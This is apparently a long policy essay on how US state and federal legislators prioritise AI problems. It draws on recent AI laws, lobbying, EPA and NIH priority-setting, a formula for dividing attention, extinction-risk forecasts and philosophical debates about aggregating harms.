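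Over the same three years, the share of Congress's messages about AI that discussed ethics rose from almost nothing to about half. The Twitter users' interest in ethics grew only slightly, so something else probably caused the shift in Congress. Researchers and advocacy groups are plausible causes, though Schiff did not measure what they did. The shift also came before ChatGPT, when few voters had knowingly used AI.

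### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

The federal government can pressure state legislatures in ways no company can, because it can sue states and withhold federal money from them. President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and make states that had them ineligible for some federal broadband money. It also asked Trump's advisers to propose a federal law that would override, or *preempt*, conflicting state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI.

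These exemptions limit only the proposed federal law, so the task force remained free to sue over a child-safety law. Still, state legislators who wanted to avoid a fight could infer from them which AI issues were safer to take up. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, thinks the order may have helped steer states towards child safety and data centres. Two states, both under Democratic control, passed companion chatbot laws in 2025. Fourteen passed such laws or similar ones in the first half of 2026, and Republicans held the governorship and both chambers in eight of those states.

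Brennen also thinks both subjects would probably have attracted a lot of attention anyway, and for child safety this is the better explanation. New York and California had acted before the order, and the lawsuits and Senate testimony of 2025 had already alarmed legislators elsewhere. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counts 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and links many of them to high-profile incidents. Child safety's popularity may even have led to its exemption, since the White House had good reason to exempt a subject that both parties already supported, especially after the Senate had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws earlier in 2025.

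Laws on other subjects give little sign that Trump's exemptions steered legislators. If they had, data centre laws should also have multiplied, but states had passed 28 by July 1, 2026, compared with 27 by the same date a year earlier. Those laws did shift from tax breaks towards restrictions, but rising electricity bills could explain that. States' own use of AI, which Trump also exempted, is not among the trends Brennen describes. Consumer protection legislation grew, though Trump had not exempted it. States passed at least six laws on health insurers' use of AI, and Connecticut and Nebraska restricted AI-driven pricing.

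The order may have discouraged some states from passing any AI laws. By July 1, 29 states had passed them, down from 39 a year earlier, though ten of the remaining states were still in session. The funding figures are weak evidence that states held back for fear of losing broadband money. States without new AI laws had an average of $921 million in broadband funding, compared with $742 million for the others, but the gap depends on California, which had not yet passed an AI law that year and was widely expected to. Brennen calculates that once California acts, the states with AI laws will have the higher average. Legislators also had other reasons to expect Washington to undo their work. In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a bill to override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

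### Colorado's discrimination law and its replacement

Colorado passed a law in 2024 to protect people from discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and insurance. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent discrimination, assess risks, and publish details of how they used the software. The companies that would have had to comply knew it would apply to them, while the many people it protected were mostly unaware of one another. Olson would have expected such a law to struggle, and it never took effect.

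Businesses opposed Colorado's 2024 AI law from the start. In 2025 the legislature twice failed to agree on amendments and instead postponed the law from February to June 2026. That October Governor Jared Polis appointed an 18-member group to propose changes. *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that he did so on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and that the group held some of its meetings in private. The group published a unanimous proposal in March 2026. A bill much like the proposal was introduced on May 1 and passed on May 12, and Polis signed it two days later.

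The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* lists companies' risk management programmes among the other requirements removed. Companies must still disclose that they use automated technology in important decisions. A person who gets a bad result can ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and request a human review, where that is "commercially reasonable". The change shifts most of the work from the company to the person it turned down, who may not know what to ask for.

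One rival explanation is the lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI filed in April 2026 to block the old law. The Justice Department moved to join the case, and Colorado's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement (Alston & Bird, 2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) points to wider worry about over-regulation, including Trump's campaign against state laws and a European agreement in May to delay parts of the EU's AI Act. The dates count against most of this. Polis's group started work two months before Trump's order, which singled out Colorado's law for criticism, and it published its proposal before both the lawsuit and the European agreement. Still, the lawsuit probably made legislators keener to pass something before their session ended.

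Another explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that the 2024 law may have been difficult to carry out and the new one may be a reasonable compromise. Polis expressed reservations when he signed the original. The same Democratic senator, Robert Rodriguez, sponsored both laws, and a coalition of labour and progressive groups called itself "cautiously optimistic" about the second. But a coalition that expects to lose may welcome whatever it can save, so its approval is weak evidence of how evenly matched the two sides were.

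Brennen reports that broad laws against algorithmic discrimination made almost no progress anywhere in 2026, and party differences may help explain why. Jacobson and colleagues found that Republicans tended to turn against AI bills once debate centred on racial bias. That opposition would be enough to stop such bills in many states, even without lobbying. Party differences can't explain what happened in Colorado, however, because Democrats controlled the legislature throughout.

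### Chatbot bills drafted with company help

Early in 2026, legislators in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska considered chatbot bills that closely resembled one another. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared the bills with a law that Oregon had just passed and found that they differed from it in similar ways. Five of the six exempted chatbots built into another service, which could exclude some of Google's and Meta's most popular products. The bills limited people's ability to sue, in some cases leaving enforcement entirely to the state attorney general. They also narrowed when a company had to treat a user as a child.

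Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and a company representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. NPR reports that the industry had heavy input into many state chatbot bills, and that some of those enacted in 2026 will exempt the majority of the most popular chatbots. Part-time legislatures, with fewer than two staff per member, have an obvious reason to accept text that someone else has written.

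Similar wording does not prove that a company wrote it, because legislatures often copy one another and these six had Oregon's law to copy. But the six bills also shared exemptions that Oregon's law lacked, so some coordination is likely. A vice president of Chamber of Progress, a trade group that counts Google and OpenAI among its members, told Transformer he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". The group had its own objection to the rules on child users, arguing in Hawaii that they could force companies to verify ages or collect excessive data about what users do. Company support did not guarantee passage, and by March Nebraska's bill seemed likely to die in committee.

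California is the clearest counterexample. A week after Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the child-safety group Common Sense Media filed a ballot measure that reused much of its text (MultiState, *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*). In 2026 Padilla and Bauer-Kahan returned with SB 1119, which requires AI companies to determine users' ages and give parents more control. The state Senate approved it by 39 votes to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to speak to Newsom about the legislation, but the legislature passed it days later (Gizmodo, *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*). Companies seem to have more influence over the details of a child-safety bill than over whether a legislature takes the subject up, probably because few politicians want to vote against protecting children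 and few voters read a bill's definitions.

### Lobbying and election spending

Lobbying totals are a poor guide to influence because they rarely show which side of a bill a company was on. Google registered to lobby on 17 California bills in 2025 but publicly stated its position on only one, according to The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025). It also paid business groups that lobbied on its behalf.

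Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that super PACs funded by the AI and cryptocurrency industries spent $250 million on the 2026 midterms. In competitive races, most of the money supported candidates who lost. Most Republicans supported by AI super PACs also lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

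The industry did better in one primary. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for the news site The Intercept, reports that the two main AI networks, Leading the Future and its pro-regulation rival Public First, spent $50.7 million on primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing a single candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature (figures summarised in Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). Bores lost in June, but the result does not show that the industry beat him, since both sides spent money and a primary depends on much besides AI.

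The spending may have been meant mainly to deter legislators rather than to win seats. A legislator who sees $21 million spent on one sponsor of an AI bill may decide not to sponsor such a bill, and that decision would not show up in the election results. Bores thought the money had the opposite effect and told The Intercept that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, so the defeats in November are weak evidence about what their money can do.

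## The view that attention should follow expected harm

People who think attention should follow expected harm want a government to add up the harm that each problem does to everyone it affects, and then spend its time where it can prevent the most. Events and lobbying may explain which AI bills pass, but neither is a good reason for a legislator to take up one problem before another. A death is just as bad if reporters miss it, and job applicants who lose $10 each have lost it whether or not anyone lobbies for them.

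The main argument for this view is impartiality. The economist John Harsanyi proposed judging a society from the position of someone with an equal chance of being any person in it. That person wouldn't know whether a chatbot, a hospital program or a hiring tool would hurt them. They would want the government to work on the problem where it could prevent the most harm, considering both how likely each problem was to affect them and how bad it would be. They might also care about rights and fairness, but they would have no reason to favor a problem because it had better lobbyists.

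Graham (2020), who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, argues in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* that weighing benefits against costs has helped to protect and advance valuable lifesaving rules. He disputes the reputation that ranking by harm has for blocking rules, which exists because businesses often argue that a rule costs more than it is worth.

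### How the EPA ranked its problems

In the 1980s, the administrator of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had about 75 career managers and experts compare 31 problems, from pesticides on food to abandoned waste sites, to find out whether the agency was working on the right things. The result was EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987). In a later survey, 272 experts rated AI risks in a similar way.

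*Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (Morgenstern, 1987) explains how the agency ranked environmental problems by risk. Morgenstern directed the agency's policy analysis office. Four groups worked for about nine months, one each on cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" losses such as damaged buildings and hazy views. Each group ranked the problems by the risk that remained with existing controls in place. No one tried to combine the four kinds of risk, so the project produced four separate rankings and no overall ranking.

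The groups had less data than they had hoped. They had good figures on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, for example, but hundreds or thousands of other chemicals might have belonged in the same category. The staff had to judge whether the 30 were typical or whether the EPA had studied the worst ones first. Morgenstern calls the whole exercise expert opinion rather than objective analysis, though the participants ended up confident that the large differences in their rankings were real.

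They then compared the rankings with the agency's programmes and with national polls:

| Problem | Remaining risk, as staff ranked it | EPA effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare | Low | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Low | Medium |
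| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |

Overall, the EPA's priorities were closer to public opinion than to its own staff's estimates of risk, in large part because Congress had written the public's worries into law. The agency administered nine major statutes, many with detailed deadlines, and could not meet every deadline. Nobody accepted more important work as an excuse for missing one. Morgenstern adds that a homeowner worried about a nearby waste dump is not impressed to hear that other dumps scored higher on a hazard ranking.

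The mismatch doesn't prove that the EPA had its priorities wrong. The staff ranked some problems that were mainly other agencies' responsibility, such as consumer products, so low EPA effort did not mean the government was ignoring them. Other risks were low because the agency had worked hard on them. Industrial water pollution, for example, might have returned if the EPA had moved its inspectors elsewhere. This defence is weaker for hazardous waste, where Morgenstern says the risks appeared low even without much past effort.

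The staff had also deliberately left out how hard each risk would be to reduce, partly to make the project less threatening to participants. The EPA's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, corrected this in *Reducing Risk* (1990). The report's first recommendation was to target the best opportunities for reducing risk, which may not involve the largest risks. The board also wanted the EPA to weigh damage to ecosystems as heavily as damage to human health. The EPA's administrator, William Reilly, released the report with a speech, *Aiming Before We Shoot* (1990), and asked for a national debate about it.

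Reilly could change little by himself. GAO's *Meeting Public Expectations With Limited Resources* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, notes that the EPA could move no more than $1 million between parts of its programmes without formal approval from Congress. It also describes a symposium at which a lawyer for a House committee reminded the experts that Congress has to respond to what the public thinks is serious. Even the Science Advisory Board had declined to rank risks to human health, which would have required judgments that toxicology can't settle, such as whether a risk to infants is worse than the same risk to the old.

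### Breyer's proposal and the cost of saving a year of life

Stephen Breyer wanted a new institution to rank risks. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), written while he was a federal appeals judge, he argued that public alarm, hasty laws and over-cautious technical assumptions reinforced one another. He said agencies picked subjects almost at random, then spent huge sums removing the last tenth of a risk. One of his examples was a lawsuit over $9.3 million of extra cleaning at a waste site in New Hampshire. The soil was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of it on 70 days a year. The extra work would have raised that to 245 days, but the site was a swamp and no children played there.

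Breyer proposed that a small group of career officials, with experience in several agencies and in Congress, compare risks across the whole government and shift resources between programmes. They would need prestige, authority and some protection from politics. That protection is the plan's attraction but also its weak point, because it would give voters less chance to object to the officials' decisions. Like the EPA's experts, the officials would have no technical way to weigh cancer against dying fish, so they would have to make the same moral choices.

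To measure the consequences of bad priorities, Harvard researchers collected cost estimates for 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States (Tengs et al., 1995, *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*). The median cost of saving one year of life was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. Some measures saved more money than they cost, and others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved.

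In *Dying Too Soon*, a report for the National Center for Policy Analysis, a think tank, Tengs (1997) later tested the rule that money should go where it affects the most people. Tengs compared ways of dividing the $210 million a year that Americans were spending on ten of these measures. The existing spending saved 7,645 years of life a year. Giving priority to the measures that affected the most people would save 8,999, and giving priority to the most cost-effective measures would save 9,325.

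Counting people achieved four-fifths of the possible improvement, but mostly by luck. One measure, advising pregnant women to stop smoking, saved money and accounted for most of the years of life gained, and both rules funded it in full. The measure that affected the most people was seat belts on school buses. Tengs's figures imply that fitting them to every bus would take about a quarter of the money and save only about 19 years of life a year, because children very rarely die in bus crashes. Banning asbestos in one type of brake protected only a few workers, but it cost about a hundredth as much per year of life saved.

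For a larger set of 185 measures, Tengs calculated that the same $21.4 billion a year could save 1.23 million years of life instead of 592,000. Heinzerling (2002), a law professor, attacked this famous result in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*. The EPA, Heinzerling found, had never put into effect 79 of the 90 environmental measures in the set. Tengs had treated only 20 of the 185 measures as completely unused, so the calculation reallocated money from at least 59 rules that had never taken effect.

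That is an embarrassing mistake, but it can't account for the whole result. All the government regulations in the data together cost $4.11 billion, less than a fifth of the total, so most of the money could still be reallocated if they were excluded. Heinzerling's complaint that the study counted only deaths is more damaging. A rule that prevented infertility or damage to children's brains would get no credit for doing so. A ranking of AI issues by years of life would have the same fault, because it would give no weight to fake nude pictures, lost jobs or wrongful rejections unless they led to deaths.

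### Whether medical research money follows disease

Medical research offers a better test of whether a government's attention follows harm, because health statisticians have a common measure of harm, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost. A disease's total combines years lost to early death with years lived with the illness, weighted by how disabling it is, so the total reflects both how many people the disease affects and how badly.

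In 1999 Cary Gross, Gerard Anderson and Neil Powe compared research funding for 29 conditions at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, with several measures of each condition's importance. Neither the number of people who had a disease nor the number of new cases predicted its funding. Deaths were weakly related to funding. Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) were the best predictor and explained 39% of the variation. On this evidence, NIH funding followed harm to some extent but hardly followed the number of people affected.

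Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues (2011), in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*, repeated the comparison with funding from 2006, after Congress had pressed the NIH to explain its priorities. DALYs now explained 33% of the variation in funding. The NIH spent about $5,000 on AIDS for each healthy year of life lost to it, and about $73 on depression. Gillum and colleagues also measured the number of news stories about each disease and the income of charities devoted to it. Diseases with more news coverage got more money, but after allowing for DALYs, only charity income was still linked to funding. That fits the organised-interests view better than the events view, though charities may also form around diseases that already have well-funded researchers.

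The link between funding and burden looks much weaker in later figures. Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens*, found that no measure of burden explained more than about 5% of the variation in funding in 2019, even when AIDS was excluded. Much of the difference comes from the method. Gillum and colleagues used logarithms, which reduce the influence of a few very large programmes, while Carter and Gevorkian used plain percentages. One recent drop was real, however, because in 2016 politicians greatly increased funding for Alzheimer's disease while its share of the burden stayed the same. Ballreich and colleagues (2021), in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, found a fairly stable correlation between DALYs and funding, at 0.30 in 2008 and 0.34 in 2019, which corresponds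 to roughly 10% of the variation.

In *Burden of Disease and NIH Funding Priorities*, the NIH gives reasons for not funding research by current burden alone. An epidemic that doctors have contained, such as Ebola, does little harm now but could do a great deal, and a disease close to a cure may deserve a final effort. Research on one disease can also help treat another, as AIDS research did for hepatitis C. These reasons are sound, but they don't obviously explain the low figure for depression, which caused the loss of more healthy years than any other condition on Gillum and colleagues' list.

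### How to divide a fixed amount of attention

Suppose a legislature cares about nothing except reducing harm. It still shouldn't divide its time in proportion to harm, because the first hearing on a neglected subject usually achieves more than the twentieth. A simple formula captures this. If an issue does harm H when nobody attends to it, then giving it an amount of attention a removes

H × (1 − e^(−k × a))

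where e is about 2.718 and k measures how quickly attention works. With k = 1, the first unit of attention removes 63% of the harm, and the next removes 63% of what remains. The benefit of adding a little more attention is

k × H × e^(−k × a)

which shrinks as a grows. If the last hour spent on one issue prevented more harm than the last hour spent on another, the legislature could do better by moving an hour across. At the best split, these last benefits are equal. For two issues with the same k, this means

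H₁ × e^(−k × a₁) = H₂ × e^(−k × a₂)

Taking logarithms gives a₁ − a₂ = ln(H₁ ÷ H₂) ÷ k. If the total amount of attention is A, the larger issue should get

a₁ = A ÷ 2 + ln(H₁ ÷ H₂) ÷ 2k

unless this comes to more than A, in which case it should get everything.

Suppose two issues have harms of 100 and 10, k = 1, and there are four units of attention to divide. Half the natural logarithm of 10 is about 1.15, so the larger issue gets 2 + 1.15 = 3.15 units and the smaller one gets 2 − 1.15 = 0.85.

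| How the legislature splits its attention | Larger issue | Smaller issue | Harm left, out of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the larger issue | 4 | 0 | 11.8 |
| In proportion to harm | 3.64 | 0.36 | 9.6 |
| Best split | 3.15 | 0.85 | 8.6 |
| Equally | 2 | 2 | 14.9 |

The smaller issue does 9% of the harm and should get 21% of the attention, but that share depends heavily on how much attention there is. With only two units, the smaller issue should get nothing, because even the last moment spent on the larger issue does more good than it would on the smaller one. With twenty units, the smaller issue should get 44%. A legislature might therefore be minimising harm even if it ignores a real problem entirely or gives a minor one nearly half its time, so the ratio of bills to harm alone can't show whether it is.

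This makes the NIH's figures a little less odd. Gillum and colleagues estimate that a disease with twice the burden got 37% more money, which works out to about 2.8 times the money for ten times the burden. In the example above, the larger issue gets 3.7 times the attention for ten times the harm. A less-than-proportional response is therefore not a sign of a mistake. The large differences in funding between diseases with similar burdens are harder to defend.

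If the smaller issue is three times easier to fix, so that its k is 3, it gets less attention when there are four units in total, 0.70 instead of 0.85, because it needs less. The harm removed from it still rises from 5.7 to 8.8. When attention is very scarce, the easier issue gets more attention than it otherwise would. With two units in total, it gets 0.2 instead of nothing.

Past attention matters just as much. If the larger issue has already received three units of attention, perhaps because an older law covers most of it, only about 5 of its original 100 points of harm remain. Of the next four units, the larger issue should then get 1.65 and the smaller issue 2.35, even though the larger issue began with ten times as much harm.

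People in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, call these three considerations *scale* (how much harm a problem does), *tractability* (how much of that harm extra effort would remove) and *neglectedness* (how little effort others have already made). Morgenstern used similar reasoning in 1987 to defend moving effort towards problems that the EPA had neglected. He suspected that the first steps on any large risk, such as research, public education and preparing legislation, were extremely cost-effective, and later steps less so. He admitted that nobody had done the analysis to check.

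The formula assumes that every bit of attention does some good, which is often untrue of legislation. Ten hearings that never lead to a law may achieve very little. If neither issue improved until it had received three units, a legislature with four should spend them all on the larger issue, because a single unit would do nothing for the smaller one. The formula also assumes that harm, once removed, stays away, but rules need continuing inspection. Still, its main lesson holds under most assumptions. Legislators should choose the next hearing by how much harm it would prevent, which depends only partly on the total harm an issue does.

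### Small chances of catastrophe

The hardest cases for this view are disasters that are unlikely but would harm everyone if they happened. Some researchers think that very capable AI could escape human control and kill everybody, or help someone release an engineered disease. Ranking issues by the number of people exposed would put every imaginable disaster of this kind in joint first place, because each would expose the whole population. Regulators can distinguish the serious threats from the far-fetched ones only by how probable they are.

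A small change in a threat's estimated probability can move it from the bottom of a list to the top. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance each year of everyone dying amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year. A one-in-ten-thousand chance amounts to 800,000. Better data on road deaths might change the official count by a few per cent, but not by a factor of a hundred.

Forecasts about AI differ enough to change how high it would rank among a government's priorities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and people with excellent forecasting records debated the risk of human extinction for several months. The median forecaster with an excellent record gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. If the US government counted only Americans alive today and spread the risk evenly over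 the years to 2100, the lower forecast would come to about 17,000 expected deaths a year and the higher one to about 130,000. Around 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so AI extinction would rank well below road accidents under the lower forecast and well above them under the higher one.

Counting future generations makes the expected harm far larger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that so many people could live in the future that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least as much as saving a hundred million lives. Anyone who accepts this will put extinction ahead of nearly everything else, even if it is very unlikely.

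Governments often do the reverse and *discount* future benefits, counting them for less the later they come. Tengs and colleagues used a rate of 5% a year. Heinzerling points out that at this rate a billion deaths 500 years from now count for less than one death today, which most people would find absurd. Discounting makes much less difference to a disaster that might come soon. At 5%, a death ten years away still counts for about three-fifths of a death today.

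Critics reply that these probabilities are too uncertain to rank issues by. Statisticians can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past journeys, but they have no comparable record for human extinction. If a ranking depends on whether the chance of extinction is 0.38% or 3%, a government that uses it is choosing which forecasters to trust. Advocates can also push a cause to the top of the list by describing a big enough disaster and insisting that its probability isn't zero. Even the direction of a law's effect may be uncertain, since a rule that slows careful companies could help careless ones.

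Other forecasts from the same tournament give the critics some support. The forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups greatly underestimated the speed of progress, which is a good reason to distrust their precise figures but not to think the risk is smaller than they said.

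The critics are right that nobody should rank catastrophic risks precisely. But leaving such a risk off the list has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, which is harder to defend than any of the forecasts. The EPA's staff faced a mild version of this problem with thousands of untested chemicals, and they didn't assume the chemicals were harmless.

The allocation formula also suggests that the uncertainty matters less for dividing attention than for ranking issues. In the example with four units, if the larger issue were ten times worse, it would gain only 0.85 units, which is all that the smaller issue had. If it were ten times milder, it would lose 1.15 units and still deserve half the attention, because the two issues would then be equal. A government that can't say whether extinction ranks above road deaths can still conclude that extinction risk deserves some of its time,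 particularly as road safety already has large agencies and decades of law. Morgenstern's first steps, research and preparing legislation, are worth taking even if the lower forecasts are right, but a ban on a product that millions of people find useful would need a much firmer estimate.

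## The view that the number of people affected is the wrong guide

Adding up expected harm corrects some faults of a head count, but it still lets enough small losses outweigh any grave one. If the invented shopping chatbot that cost some users $20 had ten times as many users, it would rank above the hospital program, even though no individual shopper would lose more and the patients would be no better off. Some people think this result is wrong. Others object that a count ignores who the victims are, or leaves out things the public reasonably cares about.

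### Many small losses against one grave loss

Taurek (1977), the most radical critic of counting, imagined in *Should the Numbers Count?* having a scarce life-saving drug. One person, David, needs all of it, while five others need only a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to decide between David and the five, because nobody suffers more than one death and so five deaths are not a loss five times as great as David's. Taurek argued similarly that many people's slight headaches do not give anyone a migraine, so a crowd could not decently ask a stranger to bear severe pain to spare each of them a slight one.

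Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that a person can sensibly judge fifty headaches of their own to be worse than one migraine. If suffering adds up within one life, he argued, Taurek needed to explain why it doesn't add up across several. Parfit also argued that saving the five doesn't treat David as less important than anyone else, because more people count for more only as a result of each person counting equally.

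Taurek allowed an exception for public services. A coast guard captain with one ship should head for the larger group of stranded islanders, because the ship belongs to all of them and they would have agreed to that rule in advance. They would have reason to agree, because the rule improves each person's odds. If six people didn't know which of them would need the whole drug, each would have a five-in-six chance of surviving under a rule of saving the most, compared with one in two under a coin toss. This is close to Harsanyi's argument for impartiality.

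But the agreement breaks down if a few islanders already know that they live at the far end of the island, because they would be paying for a ship that always sails to somebody else. People who speak a minor language that voice software misunderstands are in much the same position. A legislature that always dealt with the largest group first might never reach them, so they would have no reason to agree to the rule.

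Few philosophers have fully accepted Taurek's view, and the best-known attempt at a middle position has changed a good deal. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) held that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject every principle that would allow it. People could object only on their own behalf, so they could not pool their complaints. In one of Scanlon's examples, a technician is getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match, and the station can rescue him at once only by interrupting the match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thought the station should interrupt it however many people were watching.

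Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, now calls the ban on adding up different people's claims a mistake. If four strangers are stranded on one rock and three on another, each of the three has a claim that counterbalances the claim of one of the four. One person on the larger rock still has a claim that nothing counterbalances, so the rescuer must save the four. Scanlon still thinks the technician comes before the viewers, but now because the viewers' enjoyment isn't relevant to that decision. It would be relevant to when the station schedules its maintenance. He admits that he has no general account of when a reason is relevant.

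Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposes that a lesser harm counts against a graver one only if the person facing it could permissibly avoid it rather than save a stranger from the graver one. On this view, a person may let a stranger die to avoid becoming paraplegic, but not to avoid a headache, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death but no number of headaches can. In a survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, 64% gave this pair of answers about what can outweigh a death. Another 31% thought that no number of either could, and 4% thought that enough of either could. Voorhoeve warns that people with an interest in the question were probably more likely to respond.

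Kneer and Viehoff, in *Partial Aggregation*, ran three experiments with 383 participants in total and found the same pair of judgements to be widespread among lay people. They also asked participants when they could put themselves before a stranger. The answers did not significantly correlate with participants' views on which harms count, so Voorhoeve's test probably doesn't explain why people hold the view, though it may still be a good rule.

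The main objection is that a chain of small steps leads back to the conclusion Voorhoeve wants to avoid. If one death is less bad than a million broken legs, and a million broken legs are less bad than ten billion mild headaches, then one death is less bad than ten billion mild headaches. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) argues that anyone who rejects this conclusion must either find the step that fails or deny that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next. Norcross adds that governments sometimes raise speed limits, which gives many drivers a little convenience and kills a few people, and that most of us think this can be reasonable.

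Risk makes the objection harder to answer. If five million people with headaches each drive to a pharmacy, and each trip carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, about five of them will die, even though each trip is sensible. Norcross (1998) uses these figures in *Great harms from small benefits grow* to argue that most people are already committed to trading lives for headaches. Dougherty (2013) makes a similar argument in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* about repeatedly taking the same tiny risk. A regulator who allows a useful product with a very small risk of death makes the same trade for everyone.

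One answer is that the drivers take the risk for their own benefit, and nobody chooses which five die. That difference is real, but it justifies the risk only when the same people get the benefit and bear the risk. It would excuse a medical chatbot that very rarely harms the patients it usually helps, but not software that saves an insurer's customers a few dollars each by wrongly refusing treatment to a handful of very sick ones.

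Another difficulty, which Kneer and Viehoff take from the philosopher Patrick Tomlin, arises because bills often deal with several harms at once. Suppose that ten people facing severe impairment narrowly outweigh one person who is dying. Now add one person with a mild impairment to the dying person's side and a billion such people to the other. On the simplest version of Voorhoeve's view, the billion don't count, because they are competing with a death, but the one does, because that person is competing only with severe impairments. The balance could therefore tip towards the dying person's side, even though the other side gained far more people. Philosophers have since devised versions that avoid this by matching claims level by level. These versions are complicated, and critics doubt that an agency could apply any of them, since there is no agreed list of which harms count against which.

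The case against counting people therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Taurek's. The number of people affected should determine which harm takes priority when both are similarly serious, as when two programs wrongly refuse urgent treatment. It is a poor guide when one harm is trivial to each person and the other ruins lives, though nobody knows exactly where to draw the line.

Small losses also count for more when they keep falling on the same person. Scanlon has always allowed losses to one person to be added together. He gives the example of pollution, where each act does almost nothing to anyone but many acts together can make one person ill. Similarly, an applicant loses little if a program wrongly rejects one application, but if fifty employers use the same program, it may keep that person out of work for a year.

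### Who the victims are

Parfit thought that much of the appeal of helping one person over many comes from that person being worse off than the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* describes a pair of cases from his later work. In the first, Blue faces 100 days of pain and many other people face 10 days each. Most of us would help Blue. In the second, everyone faces 100 days, and the choice is between sparing Blue all 100 and sparing everyone, including Blue, 10 of them. Here it seems clearly better to help everyone. Blue has as much to gain in both cases but is worse off than the others only in the first, which suggests that this was the reason for putting Blue first.

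Some governments have a formula for giving more weight to people who are worse off. The British Treasury's *Green Book* (2022), its guide to appraising policies, suggests weighting money by income:

weight = (typical income ÷ the person's income)^1.3

A $10 loss to someone with a quarter of the typical income counts as about $61. Starting in 2023, the Biden administration let American agencies use a similar formula with an exponent of 1.4, which would count the same loss as about $70. President Trump ordered the withdrawal of that formula in January 2025.

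Low income is only one reason a person may need more protection. Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that we have special duties to people whose interests depend on what we do, even if we have promised them nothing. An adult who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it, but a twelve-year-old may not recognise that it is manipulating them, can't vote, and needs an adult's help to sue. People who live on state benefits can't switch to another provider. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud in the 2010s, and its risk-scoring software treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Most Dutch voters were in no danger from that software, which is a good reason for a legislature to act before most voters complain.

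This argument conflicts much more with head counts than with expected harm. Someone who ranks issues by expected harm can give extra weight to losses that fall on poor people or children, and then add up the weighted losses. The argument conflicts with that method only if the worst-off get absolute priority, a rule hardly anyone would govern by. Under that rule, a slight benefit to one of the worst-off would come before a large benefit to any number of people who are a little better off.

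A harder problem is that politicians don't protect all vulnerable people equally. Both parties want to protect children, and children have parents who vote. Prisoners, asylum seekers and people with dementia are no more able to protect themselves, but they have fewer advocates. If a legislature passes ten laws for children and none for prisoners whom a faulty program keeps in jail, concern for the vulnerable can't be the whole explanation.

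### What the public fears

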